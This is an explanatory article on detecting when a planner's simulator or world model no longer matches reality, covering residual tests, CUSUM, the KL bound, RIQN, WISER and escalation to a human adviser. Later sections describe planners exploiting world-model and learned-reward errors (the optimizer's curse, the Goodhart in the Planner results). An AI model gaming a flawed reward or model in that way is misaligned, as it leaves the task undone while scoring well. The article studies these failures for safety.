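# Detecting when a planner's simulator no longer matches the world and asking a human for advice

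## What is a planner's simulator, and how can it stop matching the world?

Many robots, driverless cars and software agents choose what to do by predicting the result of each possible action and picking the one with the best predicted result. The part that compares the actions is the planner, and whatever it uses to make the predictions is its simulator. When the world differs from the simulator, the planner can pick a harmful action without detecting a problem, because the simulator predicts a good result. One safeguard is a monitor, a procedure that runs alongside the planner and scores how far the simulator can currently be trusted. If the score is bad enough, the agent stops relying on the simulator and asks a person for advice.

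### Planning by prediction

A planner starts from a state, a description of the situation at one moment. For a cart in a warehouse, the state might include the cart's position, its speed and the locations of the shelves. Given a state and an action, the simulator returns a predicted next state. The planner feeds that prediction back in with a second action to predict the state after that, and repeats this for as many steps as it looks ahead. It does this for several sequences of actions, scores each predicted outcome, for example by time taken or damage done, and chooses the best sequence. Many planners then carry out only the first action or two before planning again.

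An engineer may write the simulator by hand, as a set of physical equations, or a program may learn it from recorded experience. A learned simulator, usually a neural network, is called a world model. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that the two kinds rest on different assumptions. A physics simulator may come with explicit conditions under which it is valid. The validity of a learned one depends on its data and on how well it generalises from them, so its limits are harder to look up.

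The agent rarely observes the whole state. A camera cannot see behind a shelf, for example, so the agent estimates the state from its history of observations and actions. In a world model this estimate is the latent state, a compact internal description written z = e(h), where h is the history and e is the learned function that condenses it. The simulator predicts forward from z, so errors can come from the estimate or from the prediction step. Wang and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a robot approaches a partly hidden obstacle and the obstacle's location drops out of its latent state. The simulator then predicts a clear path and the planner chooses it, even though the simulator's rules of motion may be accurate.

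### A cart on a wet floor

Suppose a warehouse cart drives at v = 2 m/s. If it brakes as hard as its tyres allow, friction slows it at a rate μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration, 9.81 m/s². Its shortest stopping distance is v²/(2μg). The simulator uses μ = 0.6, which gives 0.34 m. But spilled water has lowered the true value to 0.3, so the cart needs 0.68 m.

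The planner now compares two ways of stopping at a rack. In the fast plan, the cart travels at 2 m/s and brakes half a metre before the rack. In the slow plan, it drops to 1 m/s early and brakes at the same point. The simulator predicts that the fast plan will stop the cart 16 cm short of the rack, so the planner chooses it because it saves time. On the wet floor, the cart hits the rack at about 1 m/s. The slow plan would have stopped it within 17 cm of braking.

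If the fast plan had the cart brake three metres before the rack, the prediction would still be wrong by 34 cm, but the error would do no harm. So "mismatch" here means a difference between prediction and world that could change which action is best. Wang and colleagues define a related but stricter idea, the decision-critical error. They use G(M, z, A) to denote the safety-relevant relations that a simulator M induces among the set of candidate plans A, such as which plans are feasible and which ranks safest. An error is decision-critical if replacing M with a reference simulator changes G. Whether an error is decision-critical depends on the situation and the plans being compared, so the same wrong value of μ can be harmless in a long aisle and dangerous in a short one.

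### How a mismatch arises

The simplest cause is a change in the world's rules, so that the same action in the same state now leads to a different result. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) calls this a semantic anomaly and defines it as a change in the transition function P(S′|S,A), the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The paper distinguishes it from a sensory anomaly, which changes what the agent observes but not how the world behaves. Later work keeps this distinction. *DEEDEE* (2025), which presents a newer detector, gives wind and gravity as examples of changed rules, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses vehicle tyre friction.

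A learned simulator can also fail when the world has not changed. Coverage is how well the training data represent a given region of situations and actions, and where coverage is thin, the network has to extrapolate. Inputs unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution. Wang and colleagues point out that even a large dataset can hold many observations of a scene but few outcomes of a particular action there. For example, a cart's log might cover thousands of trips down an aisle without one emergency stop. Planning makes this worse because a search for the best predicted outcome tends to find actions whose results the simulator overrates. Hodge and colleagues add that some data are too dangerous or expensive to collect, and that people use machines outside the conditions they were designed for, as when someone imports a car built for American roads into Britain. The uncertainty from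 thin coverage is epistemic, meaning that more data could reduce it, unlike uncertainty from randomness in the world.

Sometimes the simulator's state leaves out something that affects what happens next. If a cart's state consists of only position and speed, a dry floor and a wet one are the same state, so the simulator must make the same prediction for both. Wang and colleagues call this state aliasing, and one of their examples is low friction being represented as normal friction. More of the same data won't fix the problem. The cart needs another sensor, or a way to infer wetness from its recent sliding.

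The agent's sensor readings or commands may also no longer mean what they mean in the simulator. Hodge and colleagues list, among other faults, a software module that uses Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit. Wang and colleagues describe observations that are older than the present state, and commands that the machinery carries out late or only in part.

These causes are easier to tell apart in theory than in a log file. The wet floor fits two of them. If the simulator treats friction as a constant, the spill has changed the rules. If it has a variable for wetness, the rules still hold and the cart only has a wrong estimate of the state. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) describes tests for monitors that show the same overlap. In the simpler environments, "wind" cancels a share of the agent's left or right moves and reinforces moves in the other direction.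 A faulty motor could leave the agent with an identical record. Wang and colleagues note more generally that the residual, the difference between a predicted and an observed result, can come from changed dynamics, a stale observation, an outside disturbance or an action that the machine never executed as planned. Because the remedies differ, somebody has to identify the cause, which requires records of sensor timing and executed commands.

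Mismatches also differ in how much harm they do. Danesh and Fern tested trained controllers in seven simulated tasks with four kinds of sensor fault and four changes to the dynamics. In a lunar-landing task, the average reward was 213.5 under normal conditions, between 124 and 186 with sensor faults, and between 81 and 118 with changed dynamics. Changed dynamics also tended to reduce the reward more in the other tasks. But Danesh and Fern had tuned the size of each fault so that the controller would not fail at once, so we can't tell from these figures which kind is worse in practice.

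Mismatches also differ in how long they last. If a wheel hits a loose cable, one prediction is badly off and the next is fine, and there is nothing in the simulator to correct. On the wet floor, every hard stop goes further than the simulator predicts. Nasvytis and colleagues use the example of dust on a camera lens, which causes a systematic error across a series of readings, whereas ordinary noise causes scattered misreadings. To imitate this, they generate errors by the rule Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ, where ε is fresh random noise and φ sets how much of the last error carries over. With φ = 0, each error is independent. With φ = 0.95, a value they illustrate, an error takes 13 or 14 steps to fade to half its size. A planner can't distinguish the cable from the wet floor after one surprising step, but waiting for more steps takes time, and a robot moving at 2 m/s travels a metre in half a second.

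### From replanning to asking

Engineers met this problem before learned simulators were common. Atkins, Durfee and Shin (1997), in *Detecting and Reacting to Unplanned-for World States*, worked with CIRCA, a control system that joined a planner to a separate program for carrying out plans on time. Their premise was that a system with limited sensing and computing power will not notice the unexpected unless looking for it is one of its tasks. So after CIRCA's planner had built its normal plan, it built tests for three further groups of states:

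- dead ends, which are safe but from which the plan cannot reach the goal;
- states that the planner had dropped as improbable, because it could not schedule a response to everything;
- states that it considered unreachable and that lie one step from failure.

Reaching a state in the last group means that the planner's knowledge is wrong or incomplete, or that the planner chose to ignore that possibility.

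Atkins and colleagues report seven flight-simulator runs in which they made an aircraft's landing gear retract on final approach. The plane crashed in both runs without the detection tests. In three of the five runs with them, it flew around the airfield, lowered the gear and landed. In one of those three, the planner's knowledge included no way for the gear to come up by itself. The other two runs had no working command to lower the gear. One plane landed because the gear happened to lock during the extra circuit, and the other circled until it ran out of fuel. Detection gave the system more time, which was useful when there was a remedy. However, the runs were few, the emergency was simple, and Atkins and colleagues left out any state whose features were missing from the planner's knowledge. CIRCA also responded entirely automatically, making a new plan without consulting anyone.

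Two research agendas from 2016 propose that a system should be able to ask a human for help. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a cleaning robot that has learned on factory floors to use harsh chemicals and then uses them in an office. They want a system in unfamiliar conditions to perform well often, and to detect when it is performing badly, ideally so that it can act conservatively or seek human input. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) want systems to detect when they are too inexperienced to make a critical decision safely, and to query the user only when necessary. They regard the technical challenge as the same but set a higher standard. They want guarantees such as zero significant mistakes after a certain period, and for that purpose they reject methods that are right 95% of the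 time.

Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent may not be able to rely on asking a human, because it may be unclear what to ask, and in an emergency there may be no time for an answer. In their discussion of exploration, they add that the agent needs something safe to do while it waits.

### The safeguard step by step

Put together, these ideas give a sequence, here with the cart:

1. The monitor computes a score at each step. It may compare earlier predictions with what happened, or rate a planned action before the cart carries it out.
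2. It compares the score with a threshold and raises an alarm if the score is higher.
3. The agent holds its position or takes a fallback, a simple action that does not rely on the simulator. The cart slows to a crawl.
4. The agent passes the decision to a person, which is called escalation. The question might be whether to continue down an aisle where braking took twice the predicted distance.
5. That person, the adviser, replies with an instruction or a piece of information, for instance that the floor is wet.
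6. The agent resumes, within whatever limits the adviser has set.
7. An engineer, or the agent itself, corrects the simulator, perhaps by setting μ to 0.3 until the floor dries.

A system may have only some of these steps. CIRCA, for example, lacked the fourth and fifth. The fallback deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest parking a driverless car at the roadside, which is often sensible. But a robot carrying a heavy box may do damage if it stops suddenly, as Amodei and colleagues note. An aircraft in flight cannot stop. Wang and colleagues treat detection and recovery as separate outcomes because a correct alarm may still sound after the machine has passed the last point from which its backup plan works. For the cart on the wet floor, that point is 0.68 m from the rack.

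An adviser's correction can also introduce errors into the simulator. If the planner proposed 2 m/s and the adviser ordered 1 m/s, the log must record the speed the cart actually drove. Otherwise, as Wang and colleagues explain, the simulator learns to attribute the result to an action that never took place.

### Measuring a monitor

Two of the four measures that recur in the research are the false alarm rate, which is the share of normal cases in which the monitor raises an alarm, and recall, which is the share of real mismatches that it flags. Hodge and colleagues recommend that designers set a target for both together, a given false alarm rate at a given recall, because developers can't test against a requirement for "a robust OOD detector". Even a low false alarm rate can produce many alarms. A monitor that scores the cart ten times a second makes 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift,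 so a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 288 needless alarms.

Detection delay is the number of steps from when a mismatch first becomes observable to when the alarm is raised. In the cart example, the count starts when the cart first brakes harder than the wet floor allows, not when the water spills, because gentle braking works equally well on wet and dry floors.

The fourth measure, AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a random mismatch scores higher than a random normal case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three normal cases score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two mismatches score 0.3 and 0.5. The mismatch scores higher in five of the six possible pairings of a mismatch with a normal case, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A threshold of 0.25 catches both mismatches but raises one false alarm, while a threshold of 0.45 raises no false alarms but misses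 one mismatch. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it is useful for comparing monitors but not for choosing a threshold. It also doesn't measure delay. Danesh and Fern compute it over all the time points of a run, so a monitor whose scores rise only after the cart has hit the rack can still come close to 1 if the mismatch lasts long enough afterwards.

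## How do prediction errors reveal that the simulator is wrong?

The most direct monitor computes the residual, the difference between the predicted and observed outcomes, after each action. The residual is rarely zero even in normal conditions, because sensors are imprecise and no simulator is exact. The monitor therefore has to distinguish errors caused by a wrong simulator from this normal variation.

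### One large error

The simplest test divides the residual by its standard deviation in normal operation, a measure of its usual spread. Suppose the only scatter in the warehouse cart's residual comes from noise in measuring its stopping distance, with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. On the wet floor, a hard stop from 2 m/s takes 0.34 m more than the simulator predicts, which is 6.8 standard deviations. If normal errors follow a bell curve, an overrun that large would occur by chance about once in 200 billion stops. A threshold of 3 standard deviations would detect the overrun on almost every such stop, but it would also raise a false alarm about once in 740 normal stops.

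Whether the monitor detects a slide depends heavily on how much normal stops vary. If their standard deviation were 0.2 m, the same slide would be an error of only 1.7 standard deviations, and the monitor would miss it. If the cart measures several things, dividing each error by its own standard deviation is not enough, because a long stopping distance is normal at high speed but odd at low speed. A common remedy is the Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for which measurements normally rise and fall together.

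### Many small errors

Now suppose worn tyres have lowered the friction coefficient from 0.6 to 0.55. Each hard stop is about 3 cm longer than predicted, or 0.62 standard deviations. With a threshold of 3, the cart would make 116 stops on average before one triggered an alarm.

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a better method for this problem, which came from industrial quality control. His cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the errors:

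Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + rₜ − k)

Here rₜ is the latest residual in standard deviations, and k is an allowance subtracted each time so that ordinary scatter does not accumulate. The sum never falls below zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold h. The usual rule is to set k to half the shift the designer wants to detect (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*, lecture slides). A CUSUM with this k detects a shift of that size sooner than any other CUSUM with the same average time between false alarms.

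For the worn tyres, k is 0.31. If four stops overrun by 0.9, −0.2, 1.4 and 0.6 standard deviations, the sum goes to 0.59, 0.08, 1.17 and 1.46. On average it rises by about 0.31 per stop, so it takes about 16 stops to reach a threshold of 5. (A closer approximation, which allows for the floor at zero and for overshoot, gives 15.) With good tyres the sum tends to fall by 0.31 per stop and keeps returning to zero, and false alarms occur about once every 210 stops. A test of single stops with the same false alarm rate would need about 41 stops to find the worn tyres. CUSUM is also no slower than that test on the wet floor, where one hard stop adds 6.5 to the sum and takes it past the threshold.

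A 3 cm error would not change which plan is best. The fast plan from the earlier example, which brakes half a metre before the rack, would still stop 13 cm short of it. But the tyres will keep wearing, and the plan will fail once the friction coefficient drops below about 0.41. CUSUM can detect the trend in the errors before then.

These figures assume that each error is independent of the last. If errors carry over from one reading to the next, as with dust on a lens, the sum can climb for a while even when nothing is wrong with the simulator, and false alarms become more frequent. Nasvytis and colleagues nevertheless criticize existing detectors for evaluating each score without using earlier ones.

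### Errors in learned simulators

A cart's stopping distance is one number with a known formula, but a world model may predict dozens of quantities, or a whole camera image, and the designer may have no formula for any of them. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2025) traces the use of prediction error in this setting to *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (da Silva, Basso and colleagues, 2006). (Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding good results.) The 2006 paper describes an agent that keeps several partial models of its environment, selects among them by how well they predict recent observations, and can create new ones. A cart built this way might have one model for dry floors and another for wet ones. The response is automatic, as it was in CIRCA, and no person takes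 part.

Danesh and Fern combined neural networks with CUSUM in 2021. Their detector, RIQN (recurrent implicit quantile network), predicts a range of likely values for each sensor reading from earlier readings. They train five models from different starting points and draw eight samples from each. The score is the average distance between the 40 samples and the actual reading, and a CUSUM turns the scores into alarms. Using five models instead of one raised the AUC by 0.03 to 0.08 in the seven simulated tasks when the models predicted one step ahead.

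RIQN's false alarm rate was between 7% and 17%, which Danesh and Fern consider far too high for practical use. It was also worse at detecting changed dynamics than faulty sensors, although changed dynamics reduced the controllers' rewards more. In the lunar-landing task, for example, its AUC was 1.00 for sensor faults and 0.82 for changed dynamics.

Danesh and Fern also varied how far ahead the models predicted. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead helped detect a slowly drifting sensor, because the error had time to grow. Predicting a single step ahead worked best for most other faults, and longer predictions typically delayed the alarm by about as many steps as they covered.

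RIQN predicts the next reading without using the agent's action as an input, while a rival detector, PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), does use it. In the review by Nasvytis and colleagues, the two tie on the tasks that Danesh and Fern designed, but RIQN does significantly worse on newer tasks with changed dynamics. This may be partly because RIQN leaves out the action. For example, a sharp slowdown is normal for a cart only if it has just braked.

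### The KL bound

Someone has to choose a threshold for each of these monitors. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* that this requires some idea of how large the unknown change will be. Their method, the KL bound, instead uses the world model to compute a new threshold at every step.

They build it on DreamerV2, a world model that learns from images. DreamerV2 keeps its latent state in two parts. One part, h, summarises earlier images and actions. The other part, z, describes the present moment. When a new image x arrives, the network can estimate z in four ways, and each estimate is a probability distribution over possible values of z:

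- p(z|h,x), the full estimate, uses the history and the new image.
- p(z|h), the prediction, uses only the history.
- p(z|h₀,x), the image-only estimate, uses the new image with an empty history h₀.
- p(z|h₀), the blank estimate, uses neither.

The monitor compares the other three with the full estimate using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. It is zero when the two are identical and large when the approximation gives a low probability to something that the original makes likely. The divergence between the full estimate and the prediction is called Bayesian surprise. DreamerV2's training already reduces it, so in familiar situations the image should add little to what the history predicts.

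The monitor raises no alarm as long as

KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)] ≤ KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀)] − KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀,x)].

The left side is the surprise, which measures the prediction's error. The right side measures how much closer the image alone brings the blank estimate, made with no history, to the full one. The error may be no larger than this improvement.

In a simplified example, an agent turns a key in a door, and z records only whether the door is open. The network uses the history to predict an 80% chance that the door is open. The blank estimate is 50%.

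1. Normally, the image shows an open door. The full estimate is 90% open and the image-only estimate 85% open. The surprise is 0.04. The right side is 0.37 − 0.01 = 0.36, so there is no alarm.
2. If the lock is broken, the image shows a closed door. The full estimate is 90% closed and the image-only estimate 85% closed. The right side is still 0.36, but the surprise is now 1.15, and the monitor raises an alarm.

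The limit can also change. If an image is too strange for the network to interpret, the image-only estimate may be further from the full estimate than the blank one is. The right side is then negative. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the monitor raises an alarm however small the surprise is.

This removes the need to tune a threshold, but the inequality is not guaranteed to hold in normal conditions. The derivation assumes that training has reduced the surprise to zero and that the network can represent the true probabilities, but a real network only approximates both conditions. Early in training, the surprise exceeds the limit and everything counts as new. Zollicoffer and colleagues show that the two sides of the inequality separate as training goes on. A fixed rule also can't be made more cautious where missing a mismatch would have serious consequences. A later section covers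 how to set a threshold by its consequences.

### Tests against RIQN and pixel errors

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents on small puzzles with keys and doors in MiniGrid, on four Atari games, and in DeepMind Control, where simulated bodies balance, walk or run. They then moved each agent to altered versions of its environment and recorded 300 episodes in each.

They compared the KL bound with RIQN and with a simpler monitor of their own, which measures the average pixel difference between two images that DreamerV2 generates, one from the prediction and one from the full estimate. They tuned the thresholds of RIQN and the simpler monitor for each environment but did not adjust the KL bound.

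The KL bound had a false alarm rate of at most 1% in every environment. The pixel monitor's highest rate was 4%. RIQN's rate was 52% in MiniGrid, between 17% and 43% in the Atari games, and 27.5% on average in DeepMind Control. RIQN was at a disadvantage because it had to predict images, while Danesh and Fern had tested it on at most 28 sensor values per step. The figure of "at most 1%" is also too imprecise to judge the KL bound for the cart, since even 0.1% would mean hundreds of false alarms in one shift.

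The table gives a selection of the results. Each cell shows the average delay in steps, followed by the AUC.

| Change | KL bound | RIQN | Pixel monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, teleportation | ≤0.01; 0.99 | 6.3; 0.95 | 0.08; 0.96 |
| Freeway (Atari), invisible cars | ≤0.01; ≥0.99 | 2.9; 0.94 | 2.3; ≥0.99 |
| Seaquest (Atari), gravity | 45.8; 0.95 | 157.3; 0.39 | 24.1; 0.88 |
| Walker, high friction | 5.9; ≥0.99 | 13.6; 0.72 | 2.0; 0.96 |
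| Cart-pole, low noise | 24.1; 0.85 | 3.7; ≥0.99 | 61.3; 0.60 |
| Quadruped, low damping | 89.8; 0.51 | 94.3; 0.43 | 49.1; 0.45 |
| Quadruped, high damping | 112.9; 0.51 | 103.0; 0.49 | 52.9; 0.42 |

The KL bound works best when the change is immediately visible, as when the cars in Freeway disappear. It detects changes in physics more slowly. In several of those cases the pixel monitor raised the alarm sooner, also with few false alarms, though it had the advantage of being tuned.

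RIQN had a short detection delay in the cart-pole task, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, but its false alarm rate there was 68%. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 68% of steps would also detect any change within a step or two, so a short delay is good evidence that a monitor works only if false alarms are rare.

On the four-legged robot, none of the monitors detected a change in damping, the resistance that slows a moving joint. The KL bound had an AUC of 0.51 and a delay of about 100 steps. Perhaps the altered movement looked too much like normal movement in camera images.

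The AUC figures for the KL bound use only the surprise, which is the left side of the inequality, so they measure how well surprise ranks the steps but don't test the moving limit. The false alarms and delays reflect how good that limit is.

How well the method works also depends on the type of world model. Zollicoffer and colleagues adapted it to IRIS, a world model built on a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. In Freeway, the false alarm rate stayed at or below 1%, but the average delay rose from almost zero to between 3 and 13 steps, and the AUC for cars that freeze in place fell from 0.985 to 0.681. They link these weaker results to situations that were rare in IRIS's training. They could not apply the bound to a diffusion model that generates images directly, because it has no latent estimates to compare. They used the pixel monitor on that model instead, and it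 did well.

### New to the agent, or new in the world?

In another MiniGrid experiment, the agent had learned to go from the left of a room, through a door, to a goal on the right. Zollicoffer and colleagues then disabled the goal and counted only contact with it as truly new. The KL bound's accuracy was 0.49, and RIQN's was 0.21.

The door caused much of the trouble. The agent always moved from left to right and did not need to look back, so the world model's training data included almost no views of the door's far side. The monitor flagged that view as new, although the door had not changed. When Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an agent from both sides of the door, the accuracy rose to 0.91.

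The alarms at the door were false if the monitor is meant to detect only changes in the environment. But the world model did predict badly there, and a planner that relied on it could have made a bad choice. Zollicoffer and colleagues leave open whether such alarms should count as false. An agent that asks people for help should ask different questions depending on the cause of the alarm. If the world has changed, the agent needs to know what is different. If the model had little training data for the situation, the agent needs to know what usually happens there, and an engineer can reduce later alarms by collecting more varied data.

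### Running the world model on a robot

In the Dreamer family, training produces a policy, a network that maps the latent state directly to an action, so developers usually discard the world model after training. Domberg and Schildbach keep it running as a monitor. At every step, DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, predicts the next 16 steps. When those steps have passed, the monitor calculates the average absolute error over all of them, and does the same for the predicted reward.

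In one simulation, Domberg and Schildbach increased gravity by 50% after a two-legged figure had walked normally for 500 steps. The figure dropped to its knees, and the prediction error rose with each later fall. In another, they tripled the gear ratio in the elbow of a robot arm that was holding a ball at a target, and the average error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0. The largest error was in the elbow's rotation speed, so the monitor also showed where the fault was.

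The same idea was tested on a real 600 g quadcopter by hitting it with a broomstick in flight. The prediction error peaked clearly, then returned to its earlier level once the quadcopter regained its balance. The normal error fluctuated more than in simulation because the simulated aircraft was not an exact copy. A monitor that divides the error by its normal spread would therefore raise false alarms if that spread were measured only in simulation, where it is too small.

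For the robot arm, a single threshold low enough to catch the fault would also have raised an alarm during normal operation, because the average error reached about 1.5 while the arm was picking up the ball normally but was 1.0 after the fault. Domberg and Schildbach found that some changes were hidden by noise in the overall average but visible in individual measurements, so they suggest monitoring those measurements separately or in groups. They illustrate their results with individual runs and report no false alarm rates or AUC.

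They also warn that a prediction error does not measure danger. A driver can correct a forward error fairly easily, while a sideways error may put the car into another lane. The monitor needs some information about the task to tell these apart. The errors still helped the engineers find flipped coordinates and delayed sensor readings when they moved the controller to the real quadcopter.

### Good rankings, late alarms

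*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, July 2026) compared eight monitors on the lunar-landing task. It introduced nine kinds of fault, each at step 166 of a 500-step run, and compared the monitors' scores with those from the same steps of a normal landing. This comparison showed that one monitor's scores rose towards the end of every landing, faulty or not. Correcting for this lowered its AUC from 0.90 to 0.54.

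PEDM had the best average AUC, 0.874, but it raised its alarm an average of 272 steps after the fault, out of a maximum of 334. Two cautious choices cause the delay. PEDM draws many possible next states and scores only the closest one, and Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score in a set of normal data. Faulty steps usually scored higher than normal steps at the same time, but seldom above the highest normal score. A monitor that tracks simple statistics over a sliding window of recent steps had a slightly lower AUC, 0.839, but raised its alarm after 49 steps on average. It may be the better choice for an agent that has to ask a person while there is still time.

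CUSUM came last, with an AUC of 0.495. This is consistent with the cart example, because how well CUSUM works depends on the numbers it adds up. The cart's residual has a stable average of zero until the tyres wear. A landing goes through flight, descent and rest, and CUSUM's score tended to rise during normal landings too.

The hardest fault to detect enlarged the lander's movements only when it fired its main engine. The best AUC was 0.636, and PEDM never raised an alarm. The AUC is low partly because the scoring counts every step after step 166 as faulty, including those with the main engine off. But a fault that appears only during certain actions is also hard to detect. The wet floor is another example, since only hard braking reveals it.

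Larger faults were also easier to detect. Mittag and colleagues multiplied each change in the lander's state by a constant, and PEDM's AUC rose from 0.608 when the constant was 1.15 to 0.927 when it was 2.2. Even at 2.2, a threshold that caught 95% of faulty steps would have raised an alarm on 17% of normal ones. The benchmark covers one environment and one trained controller, with 20 runs per fault, so the monitors could rank differently elsewhere.

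### Discarding the surprising input

An agent can keep acting after an alarm. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) presents WISER, a system that treats a surprising observation as a probable sensor fault, discards it and continues.

If the agent has several sensors, WISER searches for the combination whose full estimate differs least from the world model's prediction, again measured by KL divergence. The agent then uses only those sensors to choose its actions. Training randomly switches off sensors to prepare the world model for missing inputs.

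With a single camera, WISER first uses the world model to reconstruct the image without any history. If the reconstruction error is more than 5 standard deviations from its normal average, WISER rejects the image, and the agent acts on the world model's prediction of the current state. The longer this lasts, the further the prediction drifts from reality. When an acceptable image arrives, WISER realigns the latent state with it.

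The tests added glare, blocked views, random noise and other faults to images from CARLA, a driving simulator, and Safety Gymnasium, a set of navigation tasks with hazards. In CARLA, up to five sensors failed at once, though at least one always worked. WISER generally scored higher than the alternatives, including an agent trained on noisy images. Delayed images hurt every agent's performance. With one camera, corrupting a larger share of the images did more damage than corrupting them more strongly, which fits the problem of drift. Zollicoffer and colleagues also applied the single-camera method to Cosmos, a large model that generates video, and its average quality score on corrupted input rose from 0.755 to 0.810.

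This rule works when the sensors are wrong and the simulator is right, but it can do harm if the world has changed. Suppose the cart is sliding on the wet floor. Its position sensor shows it further forward than predicted, while a less precise sensor shows nothing unusual. A rule that prefers the sensors closest to the prediction would drop the position sensor, the only one with evidence of the spill. Zollicoffer and colleagues designed WISER for noise and faulty sensors, and they suggest that an agent relying on predictions could take a cautious action such as pulling over. A system that might meet both kinds of mismatch would need to tell them apart before discarding any sensor's readings, for example by asking a person.

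### The error comes after the action

Every monitor described here compares a prediction with an outcome, so the agent has to act before the monitor can detect an error. If the cart brakes half a metre from the rack, a fast monitor could detect the problem within a tenth of a second, when the cart is moving at 1.7 m/s instead of the predicted 1.4 m/s. But the cart is already braking as hard as it can, so it will hit the rack whether or not the monitor raises an alarm.

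Earlier actions provide a warning only if their outcomes depend on the part of the simulator that is wrong, and gentle braking does not depend on the friction coefficient. A hard stop in an open aisle would reveal the water, and the cart would only travel an extra 34 cm. An operator could therefore have the cart make a hard stop at the start of each shift. This test would detect worn tyres, but not a spill an hour later in another aisle. To prevent the first collision there, the monitor would have to check the planned stop before the cart begins it.

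## Can a monitor warn before the agent acts?

A monitor that runs before the cart brakes can use only the latest observations, the planned actions, the simulator's predictions and whatever the developers kept from training. It has to estimate from these how likely the simulator is to be wrong about this plan. This is hard because the plan the planner picks is not typical.

### Why the best-looking plan is suspect

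Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans, and its simulator makes an independent, normally distributed error on the value of each, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value. Because the plans are equally good, that is the plan with the largest error, which is about 2.5 on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this kind of overestimate happens whenever someone ranks options by imperfect estimates and takes the top one.

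The size of the effect follows from a short calculation, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out. If F(v) is the probability that one error is below v, the probability that all n errors are below v is F(v)ⁿ. With f as the density of a single error, the average of the largest one is

∫ v · n · F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ · f(v) dv.

For errors that follow a bell curve, this gives 0.85 for 3 plans, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Searching more plans makes the chosen plan more overrated, but each additional plan adds less to the error.

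The effect shrinks if the plans differ in quality. With three plans whose true values are one standard deviation apart, it drops from 0.85 to 0.22. It also shrinks if the plans share errors, because an error that raises every prediction equally doesn't change the ranking. If the errors of the 100 plans have a correlation of 0.75, the winner's predicted value is only about 1.25 too high.

In practice the errors also differ in size, which is worse for the planner because choosing the highest prediction tends to select plans where the simulator is least reliable. Suppose 90 of the plans are familiar, with errors of standard deviation 0.5, and 10 are unfamiliar, with errors of standard deviation 2. All 100 are still equally good. The plan with the highest prediction is one of the 10 unfamiliar ones about 95% of the time, and its prediction is about 3 too high.

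Robotics researchers call this model exploitation. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) treats it as a well-known problem and lists the usual remedies, which are to collect more real data where it occurs, account for the model's uncertainty, or keep the search close to the training data. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it formally. A simulator is exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment. The paper proves that such a pair always exists in large enough sets of policies, unless the simulator ranks all the policies correctly or either the simulator or the real environment rates them all the same. But the proof doesn't show that a planner will find the pair, or that the resulting mistake will be serious.

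*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often planners find such mistakes. The planner used DINO-WM, a world model that predicts in the feature space of a pretrained image network, on a task called Wall, where an agent must go through a door into another room. It searched with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. The search ran for 30 rounds, and Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after each one. The plan solved 56% of the 148 problems after 11 rounds but only 39% after 30, although the predicted cost kept falling. Extending the search to 60 rounds reduced the success rate to 28%.

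Only some planners go wrong like this. In seven of 13 combinations of world model, task and search method, the final plans failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that had been solved earlier in the search. In the other six, they failed on at most 8%. Replanning also helps. On Wall, CEM solved 88% of the problems when each search stopped after 10 rounds and the agent could make a second plan. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that all its planners were too optimistic by nearly the same amount, and found no evidence that gradient-based search exploited the model more than random sampling did.

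A world model can do well in ordinary tests and still fail on the plans that a search finds, because those tests use recorded data. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) showed a similar problem with a learned reward, using a perfect simulator so that all the errors came from the reward. The reward model agreed with 75% to 97% of held-out human or synthetic judgements. Yet in a drawer-opening task with human labels, hard search left the drawer shut in all 20 runs, while the imitation policy the search started from opened it in all 10 of its runs.

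### What a monitor can measure in advance

One signal is disagreement among several models. Developers train an ensemble, usually on the same data but from different random starting points. The models tend to agree where the data determine the answer and to differ where they extrapolate. Five models of the cart might all predict about 0.34 m for an everyday stop, but anything from 0.3 to 0.9 m for an emergency stop missing from the log. Five full models take about five times as much computation to train and run as one, so many systems duplicate only a small part of the network.

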